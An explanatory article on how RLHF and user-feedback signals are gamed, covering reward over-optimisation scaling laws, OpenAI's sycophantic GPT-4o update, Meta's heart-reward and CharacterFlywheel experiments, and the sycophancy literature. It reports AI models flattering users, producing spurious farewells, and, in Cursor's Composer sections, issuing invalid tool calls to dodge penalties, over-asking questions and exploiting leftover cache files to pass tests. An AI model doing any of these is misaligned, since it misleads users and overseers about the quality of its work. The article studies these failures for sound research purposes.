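# How feedback signals used to align AI can be gamed or distorted

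## What a feedback signal measures and where it can go wrong

Training from feedback shapes an AI system's behaviour when nobody can write the wanted behaviour down as a rule. The system produces responses, people (or a program standing in for them) judge them, and training makes responses like the well-received ones more likely. The best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), helped turn text predictors into chat assistants such as ChatGPT. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes RLHF as now one part of a longer process called post-training, which also includes imitating worked examples and practising tasks that a program can mark, such as mathematics.

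A feedback signal is any measured reaction that training or model selection treats as evidence of good behaviour, such as a thumbs-up, a choice between two answers, or agreement among several models. It is a proxy that developers can measure and reward in place of the outcome they want. The signal can go wrong because the system in training, its users and other systems can all affect it, and some ways of raising it do not improve the outcome.

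### The training loop

OpenAI's InstructGPT is the standard example. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, started from GPT-3, a model that simply continued whatever text it received. About 40 contractors helped write example answers to some 13,000 prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked four to nine of the model's responses to each of about 33,000 prompts from best to worst. A separate network, the reward model, learned from those rankings to predict which response a contractor would prefer. Finally, the language model answered about 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. The reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely. Contractors preferred the output of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to that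 of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

The language model in this loop is the policy, a rule that gives each possible response a probability. The reward model learns by reducing the following loss, averaged over many pairs of responses:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the response the person preferred, $y_l$ is the one they rejected, and $r_\theta$ is the reward model's score. The function $\sigma$ converts the difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. If both responses score the same, the predicted chance that the person picks $y_w$ is one half and the loss is 0.69. If $y_w$ scores two points higher, the chance is 0.88 and the loss drops to 0.13. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same number to every score doesn't change it.

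When developers train the policy on these scores, they usually subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model. They measure drift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-ratio of the probabilities that the policy and the starting model give to the policy's responses. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to keep the policy from over-optimizing against the reward model.

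A thumbs-up on a single reply comes without a rejected reply to compare it with, so the pairwise loss can't be computed. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses a reference point instead, and needs no separate reward model. The method measures how much more likely the policy makes a response than the starting model did, then compares that shift with the reference point, which is the policy's typical shift across responses. Trainers estimate the typical shift from mismatched outputs within a training batch, as *SLIME* (2026) explains. Training pushes responses marked desirable above the reference point and undesirable ones below it, and the push weakens as they move further. Developers can weight the two labels separately when the data contains many more of one than the other. In models of 1 to 30 billion parameters, the method matched or beat a leading pairwise method, and it could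 do so with up to 90% fewer desirable examples.

Single labels, such as a thumbs-up, are cheaper and far more plentiful than comparisons, which makes them attractive to a company with millions of users. They are probably also more distorted by factors other than the quality of the answer. A rater's mood or general generosity fully affects a single label but largely cancels out when the same person compares two answers to the same prompt.

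### Three families of signal

User feedback, the most familiar kind of feedback signal, can be explicit or implicit. Explicit feedback is a deliberate rating, such as a thumbs-up under a chatbot's reply. Implicit feedback comes from users' behavior, and Lambert's examples include regenerating an answer, closing the tab and writing an angry message. A programmer who presses a key to accept a suggested line of code also gives implicit feedback, and Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, describe a product that learns from it almost continuously. Cursor Tab, a code-completion tool, handles more than 400 million requests a day and takes one and a half to two hours to go from deployment to new data. Training on acceptances cut the number of suggestions shown by 21% and raised the acceptance rate by 28%. These gains make the tool more convenient, but acceptance is still a proxy and doesn't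 measure whether the code works a month later.

A coherence signal rewards agreement among a model's own answers, judgements or confidence estimates, much like adding up a bill three times and trusting the most common total. Developers can reward a model for matching its own majority answer, or have it criticise and revise its drafts. These methods catch occasional slips but not errors the model makes every time. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of feedback given in words, reports that self-correction gets worse when the critic shares the blind spots of the model that wrote the draft.

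Social signals, such as forum upvotes, reputation scores, or a show of hands in a committee, come from a group. For example, several copies of a model can debate a question, and training can reward the answer they converge on. Tayal and colleagues find that debate helps when the participants really differ, but that participants with shared biases reach a redundant consensus.

Coherence and social signals lack an outside check, meaning evidence about the wanted outcome that neither the model nor the rater can influence. User feedback often lacks one too. A test suite can serve as an outside check on code, as long as the model cannot edit the tests.

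### Three points of failure

A signal can fail at the person, at the reward model, or in the effect that the system has on both.

A person's rating of an output may not reflect the outcome it is meant to measure. InstructGPT's contractors judged answers to prompts that other people had written, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the contractors could misread what the user had wanted. The team also told contractors to put helpfulness first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, because it cared more about those. In an earlier robotics experiment, a simulated hand trained on human judgements of video clips learned to place itself so that it only appeared to grasp a ball. Asking the same people again does not expose this kind of failure. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) warned that good marks from the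 labellers who supplied the training data show only that the model has fitted those labellers.

A reward model may also mispredict how people will react to a response. OpenAI's reward models picked the preferred response 72.4% of the time for contractors whose labels they were trained on and 69.6% of the time for other contractors. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so these scores are close to the highest possible. But the scores are averages over ordinary responses, and training pushes the policy towards unusual ones, of which the reward model has seen few examples.

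An AI system can change the people or data that later feedback comes from. Behdin and colleagues give the example of a recommender that keeps suggesting one sort of content until the user's tastes shift towards it. A milder effect is routine with language models. Developers collect new comparisons on the current policy's responses because training on them works better, so the policy determines what people judge. Users who dislike a product also leave and stop rating it, so the average rating can rise even if no response improves.

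More labels and a larger reward model reduce errors in predicting raters' judgments, but they don't correct a rater's mistake about the outcome. A more accurate reward model will reproduce that mistake more faithfully.

### What counts as feedback gaming

Feedback gaming is behaviour learned in training that raises the feedback signal without improving the quality the signal is meant to measure. The term does not imply intention. A policy that received higher scores for longer answers will write longer answers, whether or not it has any internal representation of how it is scored.

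Random error is different because it has no direction that training can follow for long. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) works through the simplest case, in which the proxy equals true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise. Choosing responses with high proxy scores still improves true quality in this case. The improvement is a fraction of the gain in proxy score, equal to the variance of quality divided by the sum of the variances of quality and noise. If the two variances are equal, half of the gain is real. Noise therefore reduces the improvement but doesn't turn it into a decline. In practice, fresh ratings help to distinguish random error from a learned trick. When new raters of the same kind look at the response, a score that was high by luck falls, while a response that relies on a learned trick still scores well.

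Honest disagreement about values is not gaming either. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* reports substantial disagreement even among labellers who understood the task the same way and tried to be consistent. Some people want a blunt answer and others a tactful one. A policy that favours tact reflects one of these preferences, and someone should be accountable for that choice, but nobody has been deceived. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had aligned their model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers.

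Legitimate persuasion is harder to distinguish from gaming, since both work by changing the rater's mind. A user may at first disagree with a reply that points out a flaw in their business plan, then give it a thumbs-up after reading the reasons. That approval rests on reasons the user could check and would still accept afterward. If the user would withdraw their approval after learning the relevant facts, that is a sign of gaming.

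A doctor who gives bad news gently may get higher ratings than an equally skilled colleague who is blunt. If the hospital wants the ratings to measure care as a whole, the gentle doctor deserves the higher score, because a patient who takes in a grave diagnosis without needless distress has received better care. But suppose that, after years of reading ratings, the doctor has drifted from saying that the tumour has spread to saying that there are options to explore, and patients go home content but mistaken about their prospects. The score now rises because patients misunderstand their illness, which is gaming even if the doctor meant only kindness and never noticed the change. The doctor could receive identical ratings in both cases, so to tell them apart, someone has to ask the patients a day later what they believe about their illness and compare their answers with the medical record.

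If the hospital uses the same ratings to decide who is the better diagnostician, it will promote manner over skill, and doctors will learn to cultivate manner. Under the definition, being gentle then counts as gaming the rating as a measure of diagnostic skill, though the fault lies with the hospital for choosing the wrong measure, not with gentle doctors. Whether a behaviour counts as gaming depends on the outcome the signal is meant to measure, so a developer who has not named that outcome cannot tell whether a behaviour is gaming.

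### Over-optimisation

The general problem is known as Goodhart's law, popularly worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In training, it takes the form of over-optimisation, where past some point the proxy keeps rising while the wanted outcome stops improving and begins to fall. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does worse at the same task on new ones. An over-optimised model scores better on the proxy for both old and new prompts.

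The classic measurement dates from the GPT-3 era. Human labels were too expensive for the number of readings they needed, so Gao and colleagues let a reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of the human. Its "gold" score counted as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons, trained smaller proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels, and then optimised a policy against each proxy. They did this in two ways: by reinforcement learning, and by best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

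$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

with separately fitted values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each method. Both curves rise and then fall. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back at its starting level at twice that distance; the reinforcement-learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and is back at zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula on data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then tested it successfully at $n = 60{,}000$. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, and so fell off later. A larger policy peaked at almost the same distance as a smaller one. The KL penalty, in their setting, did no more than stopping early would have done.

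They attribute the downturn mainly to responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model learns to score longer answers higher, and the policy keeps making its answers longer after the extra length has stopped improving them.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same curve in methods that train on preferences with no separate reward model, so removing that component does not remove the problem. Gao and colleagues had calculated that splitting training into $k$ rounds, each with a new reward model trained on fresh feedback, should add $\beta d \log k$ to the final score. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that retraining does slow over-optimisation, but each further round helps less.

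*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives a clearer answer to how far one can safely optimise. It proves, under simplified assumptions, that the achievable gain grows like $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence. Increasing the divergence beyond roughly $\log M$ adds no gain and risks a decline, so ten times as much data justifies only about 2.3 more units of divergence. The paper's experiments, which used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, fit this result well. For the smallest proxy, growth in $\log M$ fits almost as well as growth in its square root, but in both cases the gain rises very slowly with more data.

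In these scaling experiments, the final judge was either a gold reward model or, in the study of methods without a reward model, GPT-4. The experiments therefore measure how badly a proxy mispredicts another model's judgments. Gao and colleagues say that their set-up leaves out the gap between the judge's labels and what people actually want, and that their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy actively.

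During optimisation, true quality may climb throughout, peak and fall, fall from the start, or dip and recover. Lambert calls over-optimisation unavoidable in RLHF because a learned reward is only ever an approximation. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) more exactly ties the outcome to whether the proxy's errors line up with what optimisation favours, which is when they do damage. A proxy that is wrong by the same amount everywhere does no harm, because it still ranks responses perfectly.

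*Better Call Reward* (2026) tracked a legal model's accuracy alongside its proxy reward, and accuracy seems to have fallen from the start of training. Between steps 15 and 45, the proxy rose from −0.350 to −0.088, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 44% at step 30 and 33% at step 45. On a larger set of 320 questions, the fully trained model got 141 wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and corrected only 4 of its earlier mistakes. Its answers also grew by 86 words on average, with more citations and legal jargon.

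## What happened when companies trained on their users' reactions

The scaling experiments used a model in place of the human judge, so they could not show how people respond to a policy trained on their own reactions. OpenAI, Meta and the code-editor company Cursor have since trained models on user reactions in widely used products, and their accounts describe several ways this went wrong.

### OpenAI's update to GPT-4o

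On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was markedly sycophantic, meaning it favoured what users wanted to hear over what was accurate or good for them. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring an earlier version the next day.

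OpenAI gave its fullest explanation in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It trains its chat models on several rewards, such as for correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and the weight of each reward shapes the finished model. The April update added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

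Some invented numbers show how changes that are harmless alone can do this. Suppose the primary reward takes one point off for a flattering answer, the ratings reward adds two points, and the ratings reward has a share $w$ of the total weight. Flattery then changes the total by

$$-(1-w) + 2w = 3w - 1,$$

which is negative until $w$ passes one third. One change that moves a fifth of the weight to ratings leaves flattery unprofitable. Two such changes move two fifths, and training now favours flattery.

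Before launch, OpenAI ran automated evaluations and an A/B test, in which a small number of users received the new model and the company compared their reactions with those of other users. Both gave good results. The A/B test counted thumbs ratings, choices between paired answers and usage, so its results depended partly on the same signal that training had just increased. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the launch tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the model based on the favourable results.

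*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four employees said that users in the A/B test preferred this version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees said that the tone team had opened a Slack channel to discuss it. If the employees are right, OpenAI staff had identified the problem before launch, but the company had no rule that let their concern override a good A/B result. OpenAI has since promised to block launches over problems such as deception or personality even when A/B results look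 good, and to make sycophancy tests part of its launch process.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first explained that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and it promised to give long-term satisfaction heavy weight. Looking at a longer period might not have helped, because users were also more likely to come back daily with HH, and daily returns are a slower signal than a thumbs-up. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that when OpenAI and MIT followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Unhappy people may simply use ChatGPT more, but either way a company can't take heavy use as a sign that its users are doing well.

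The version that OpenAI restored, which dated from late March, was also sycophantic, though less so. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said that the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic, and the restored version was one of them. OpenAI kept it because it had improved ChatGPT's performance in mathematics, science and coding. The reporters also found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. HH was the default for only a few days, so most of those crises, whatever their cause, probably involved other versions.

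Employees who examined HH concluded that training had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked. OpenAI's published account is more tentative, and it doesn't compare models trained with and without the thumbs reward. Researchers also dispute how much users' preferences cause sycophancy in general. The thumbs reward is therefore a likely cause of what happened in April, but nobody outside the company can say how much it contributed.

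### Meta's reward for hearts

In Meta's *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much weight their training gave to hearts. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a reply to attach a heart, and about 0.1% of replies receive one. The team preferred hearts to thumbs partly because hearts better predicted whether new users stayed. Users whose share of hearted replies on the first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5% for the same difference in thumbs-up.

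The reward model learned from a million replies, of which 100,000 had a heart. It predicted users' behaviour well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score on a fixed set of prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests. But it was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave justified refusals low scores because people rarely put a heart on a refusal. To make up for this, the team relied on separate rewards for helpfulness, with a weight of 0.7 in every run, and safety, with a weight of 0.3. Hearts had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each resulting version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

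| | No heart reward | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in rate of hearts | baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |

Hearts rose from about 1,000 per million prompts to 1,097 and 1,280. The smaller gain is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to about 19%. Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% and 16%, but these percentages mean little because only the gaps between reward scores are meaningful. If the scores follow the usual formula for turning gaps into preferences, a gap of 0.25 means that raters would choose the original model's answer about 56% of the time, a real but modest decline.

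The most visible form of gaming was saying goodbye. People often leave a heart when they end a pleasant conversation, so replies containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as the average reply to have one. The reward model learned this association, and training then made farewells more common whether or not the conversation was over. The version that gave hearts the highest weight answered a string of gibberish messages with repeated goodbyes. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

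Goodbyes explain little of the gain in hearts, though. If a reply with "bye" remains twice as likely to earn a heart, the extra farewells at a weight of 0.3 would account for only about two of the 28 percentage points. Most of the rest probably came from tone. Replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, and hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. A warmer reply to a lonely person may well be better, but the live test counted hearts and did not measure whether the conversation had done the person any good.

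Han and colleagues found that trying several weights and choosing a moderate one was an effective way to limit gaming, which they observed only at 0.3. But farewells had already nearly tripled at a weight of 0.1, though without the repetition that made the problem obvious to a reader, which suggests the boundary is less clear. Lowering the weight reduces the reward for a trick, but the trick can still increase the total reward. For future work, the team proposes rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is high. In a weighted sum, a large enough gain in hearts can make up for any loss of helpfulness. A minimum helpfulness score would prevent this for answers that fall below it.

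### CharacterFlywheel and its twelfth version

Another team at Meta had a reward model that stopped predicting users' behaviour. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The goal was to increase engagement, measured by breadth (roughly the share of days on which an average user was active) and depth (the average amount of activity among people who were active at all). Because a model cannot be trained directly on these totals, the team trained a reward model in the usual way, on annotators' choices of the more engaging of two replies. After the public launch in July 2024, the team tested each new version on live users for seven days.

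The reward model for user conversations scored version 12's replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, the highest win rate of any release. In the live test, breadth barely moved and depth fell by 2.9%, with a margin of error of 2.7 points. The reward model for internal conversations, which staff and contractors held with the characters, scored version 12's replies higher only 43.7% of the time. Nie and colleagues conclude that training had pushed the policy towards responses that the reward model could not score reliably. Gao and colleagues measured this kind of over-optimisation in the laboratory.

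Reward models for this product also became outdated quickly. One trained on comparisons up to September 2024 picked the preferred reply in October's interactive chats 50% of the time, no better than chance. A successor whose training included October's data picked it 64% of the time. The policy also benefited from newer data. Training it on prompts from the latest model's conversations produced 10.6% more depth than training it on prompts from older versions.

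After version 12, the team decided that a new version's win rate according to the reward model should stay below 65%, and ideally near 60%. The record of all eight releases after launch allows a rough check of that rule.

| Version | Win rate, user conversations | Win rate, internal conversations | Breadth | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 52.2% | 49.7% | −0.4% | +3.5% |
| 9 | 53.6% | 59.4% | +1.7% | +1.4% |
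| 10 | 63.7% | 65.8% | +2.1% | +3.8% |
| 11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| 12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| 13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| 15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.4% | +5.0% |

Nie and colleagues write that versions 13 to 15 kept to the 65% limit, but they report 68.1% for version 14, which brought the largest gain in breadth of any release. Version 11, which was among the most successful, had also exceeded 65%, before the rule existed. Strictly applying the limit would have stopped both. Any cut-off between 68.1% and 70.7% would separate version 12, the one failure, from the successes, but one failure isn't enough to determine the real limit.

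Disagreement between the two reward models seems to be a better warning sign. The gap was 27 points for version 12 and no more than 11 for any other release. A reward model of a different design, which reads two replies side by side, also favoured version 12 on user conversations, with a win rate of 66.8%, so it gave no warning. This suggests that a second reward model helps more when it is trained on different data than when it has a different design.

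The team also built models that predict what users do, such as tapping thumbs-up or continuing the conversation within ten minutes. In a small study, their scores agreed well with those of the main reward model. Nie and colleagues nevertheless judged them unsuitable for direct use in reinforcement learning, because they had found several biases:

- Users often skip the thumbs-up when a character asks a clarifying question and give it to the final answer, so the model learns to prefer wordy answers to questions.
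- They tend to rate at the end of a conversation, among the thanks and good-nights. Farewells gained from the same habit in the experiment with hearts.
- The ratio of positive to negative labels differs between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a model can predict ratings by recognising the use without assessing the reply.
- The models give too much weight to how satisfied the user already seemed in earlier turns.

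The team now uses these predictions only as additional scores when ranking candidate replies for the training data, which limits how strongly training can optimize for them.

Correcting the reward model doesn't remove every unwanted habit. In one experiment, the team hid all emojis from the reward model so it could not favour them. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the policy copied the style of earlier turns in the conversation. The team now cleans up the training prompts as well.

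### Fooling a reward model and pleasing a user

Version 12 and HH both passed tests they should have failed, but for different reasons. A reward model predicted that Version 12 would appeal more to users, but they actually used it slightly less. A company can catch this kind of failure with a week of live testing and can often fix it with new training data.

Users' ratings, choices and return visits showed that they genuinely liked HH, so a perfect predictor of user reactions would have scored it highly, and a larger A/B test would probably have confirmed the result. Finding the fault requires measuring something other than users' reactions, such as whether the model abandons a correct answer when the user disagrees with it. The hearts experiment is mostly a similar case, since the reward model correctly predicted the direction of the change and real users did leave more hearts.

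For the same reason, the good results in the CharacterFlywheel table show less than they seem to. Engagement was the company's goal, and version 13 achieved it. The seven-day tests can't show whether people had better conversations or found it harder to stop talking to the characters. An average can also hide harm to a small group, as researchers have shown with simulated users.

### Cursor's coding model

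Cursor's Composer is an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code at a programmer's request. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a training cycle that can finish in about five hours. Cursor releases a version, converts users' responses into rewards, updates the model, tests it and releases it again. In A/B tests, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

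Composer also learned to avoid bad scores. It acts by issuing tool calls, which are commands in a fixed format, and Cursor at first discarded every training example that contained an invalid call. Composer could therefore avoid the negative reward for failing a hard task by issuing an invalid call, and it began doing so on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor solved the problem by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

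Jackson and colleagues describe the broken calls as deliberate, but ordinary training could produce them without any plan. When an attempt fails, training makes similar attempts less likely. The probabilities of all possible responses must add up to one, so a response that is never penalized gains some of the probability that the others lose.

Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and it could not lose points for code it had not written. So it also learned to avoid penalties by asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, and the share of replies with edits began to fall. Cursor noticed this in its monitoring data and changed the reward.

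A reward can make holding back pay only when it should. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, show how with a simplified reward for the company's code-completion tool. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If $p$ is the chance that the user accepts, a suggestion earns on average

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25.$$

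The tool therefore does best by making a suggestion only if the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Composer's reward had no such threshold, so asking a question remained the safer choice even when the request was clear.

Meta's thumbs data had the opposite bias, against clarifying questions. Neither signal measured how useful a question was. Meta's users tended not to rate questions, and Cursor's reward did not penalise them. Composer's two tricks exploited the rules Cursor used to turn events into rewards, whereas those of HH and version 12 won users over or depended on a mistaken prediction of what users would like.

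### Do real users make cheating harder to sustain?

Jackson and colleagues argue that training on live use increases the risk of gaming but also makes it harder for a model to get away with it. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but real users have work to finish and object when the model fails them, so each attempt at gaming becomes a bug report. They also argue that if the reward captures what users want, raising it produces a better model by definition.

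The last step of the argument is true, but it doesn't show that any particular reward is reliable. HH scored higher on several measures of what users wanted, yet it was a worse model. The rest of the argument has better support. A live test exposed the problem with version 12 within a week, and users' complaints helped get HH withdrawn within days of its release. But ratings and return visits in the A/B test had favoured HH, and its loudest critics spoke out in public, where the reward did not measure their complaints. Real users are a useful check when they can recognise a fault and report it by some route other than the training signal.

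Users' reactions are a better check on code than on conversation, because broken code often fails in front of the person who asked for it. But Cursor's Composer model usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, and users might not discover a security hole until a month later. By then, a five-hour training cycle could have produced more than 140 new versions of the model. Cursor expects feedback to become rarer but clearer as its agents take on longer tasks, because users will then be judging finished work.

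Developers can also catch cheating without users' help. *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes how Cursor trained a later release by removing features from existing codebases and rewarding the model for rebuilding them so that the tests passed. In one case, the model found a leftover cache file and used it to work out a deleted function's signature. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party API. Cursor found these workarounds with automated monitoring tools. Monitoring, rather than user complaints, had also revealed the fall in Composer's edits.

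Later disclosures show that developers differ in how heavily they train on reactions. *PushGen* (2025) describes a system that writes push notifications for videos. People are much more likely to click when a notification names a pop idol or gives a specific number. The developers explored reinforcement learning but left it for later versions, because it can amplify this bias until notifications contain claims that don't match the video. For now, they train the model on examples and use a reward model only to choose among its drafts. Choosing the best of several drafts can also over-optimise, as Gao and colleagues showed, but the optimisation is weak when there are few drafts.

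RecGPT-V3, a recommendation system, rewards its model for predicted clicks instead of matches to users' past choices. The model writes short descriptive tags, which the system uses to find items for a user. An earlier version rewarded the model when its tags recovered items from the user's history. The *RecGPT-V3 Technical Report* (2026) explains that this reward often gave every attempt in a group the same score, which left the model nothing to learn from. The new reward is the average click score that the live ranking model assigns to the best items found. It distinguishes between attempts much more finely and matches the system that decides what users see. But because the score is only a prediction, training can exploit any error in the ranking model before users see the results.

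## Whether user preferences cause sycophancy

In the usual explanation of sycophancy, raters prefer answers that agree with them, and a reward model trained on their choices learns to score agreement highly. Optimisation against that reward model then makes agreement more common, and the finished model flatters its users. HH, the GPT-4o version that OpenAI withdrew, fits this account. But any of these steps might not hold, and in 2026 several research groups tested them separately.

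Sycophancy covers several behaviours, and one stage of training can increase one of them while reducing another. A model shows factual sycophancy when it drops a correct, checkable answer because the user objects. It shows social sycophancy when it protects the user's self-image, for instance by telling someone who has treated a friend badly that their reaction was understandable. Social sycophancy can't be checked against a correct answer, and some of it is ordinary kindness. Researchers also measure agreement with a user's political or philosophical opinions.

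### The original evidence

In 2022, Perez and colleagues gave models a short biography of a user with stated opinions, then asked the models for their own view. Large models tended to take the user's side. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that large models already did this after pretraining, in which a model only learns to continue text, and that RLHF neither increased nor removed the tendency. This fits poorly with the usual explanation that user preferences cause sycophancy. A later rerun on OpenAI's pretrained models found little or no such agreement.

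The main evidence that raters' preferences contribute to sycophancy came from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). Sharma, Tong and colleagues had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's preference data on 23 features, then checked which features predicted the human choice. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, though no single feature changed the chance of being preferred by more than about 6%. Raters also tended to prefer truthful responses.

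Researchers tested the preference model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive sycophantic reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. The sycophantic reply usually scored below a correction that explained the error, but it still scored higher 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. The test was severe because the researchers had picked each sycophantic reply as the best of 4,096 attempts.

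Some forms of sycophancy grew during reinforcement learning against this preference model, while using the model to choose the best of several responses reduced others. Sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning began. Sharma and colleagues therefore concluded only that human preferences were likely part of the cause.

### How strongly raters prefer agreement

A preference for agreement is harmless when the user is right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated cases where the user is right from cases where the user is wrong. They used an AI grader that first judges whether the user's claim is valid and then how far the response endorses it. They applied the grader to three sets of human comparisons. For each set, they took the share of pairs in which people preferred the more agreeable response and subtracted the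 share in which people preferred the less agreeable one.

| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid crowdworkers) | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena (users of a public site) | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement was weak, and ties were the most common result in all three datasets. In each, the preference was stronger for valid factual claims than for claims overall. But a reward model can still learn sycophancy from good choices. If users in the data are mostly right, responses that agree with them score highly because they are usually correct, and the reward model may keep rewarding agreement when a user is wrong.

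The Chatbot Arena figure for invalid moral claims is the most worrying, and it may be partly because voters there judge replies to their own prompts, as do people who press thumbs-up in ChatGPT. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because that person may share the misconception in the prompt. The three datasets also differ in their topics, instructions and models, so comparing them can't establish whether this explains the figure.

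### When optimisation amplifies agreement

Shapira and colleagues derive the exact condition under which training on a reward increases sycophancy. They start from the best possible policy under a KL penalty, which reweights the starting model's responses:

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

Here $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the strength of optimisation, which rises as the penalty weakens. Let $A$ equal 1 if a response endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't, and let $p$ be the starting model's chance of endorsing it. Training then changes that chance by

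$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}_{\text{base}}(A,\, e^{\beta r})}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[e^{\beta r}]} = \frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[e^{\beta r}]}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average values of $e^{\beta r}$ among agreeing and non-agreeing responses. In words, sycophancy grows exactly when agreeing responses have the larger average weight. Under weak optimisation, this means that agreeing responses earn a higher average reward than corrections.

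Suppose every agreeing response scores 1, every correction scores 0, and $\beta$ is 1. A model that initially agrees with false beliefs 20% of the time ends at 40%, while one that starts at 1% ends below 3%. The same biased reward therefore increases sycophancy much more when earlier training has not already made agreement with false beliefs rare.

Under strong optimisation, a few high-scoring responses can matter more than the average. Suppose one agreeing response in ten scores 5, the other nine score −1, and corrections score 0. Agreeing responses then average −0.4, and weak optimisation ($\beta = 0.1$) slightly reduces sycophancy. At $\beta = 1$, the response scoring 5 has 148 times the weight of a correction, and sycophancy rises.

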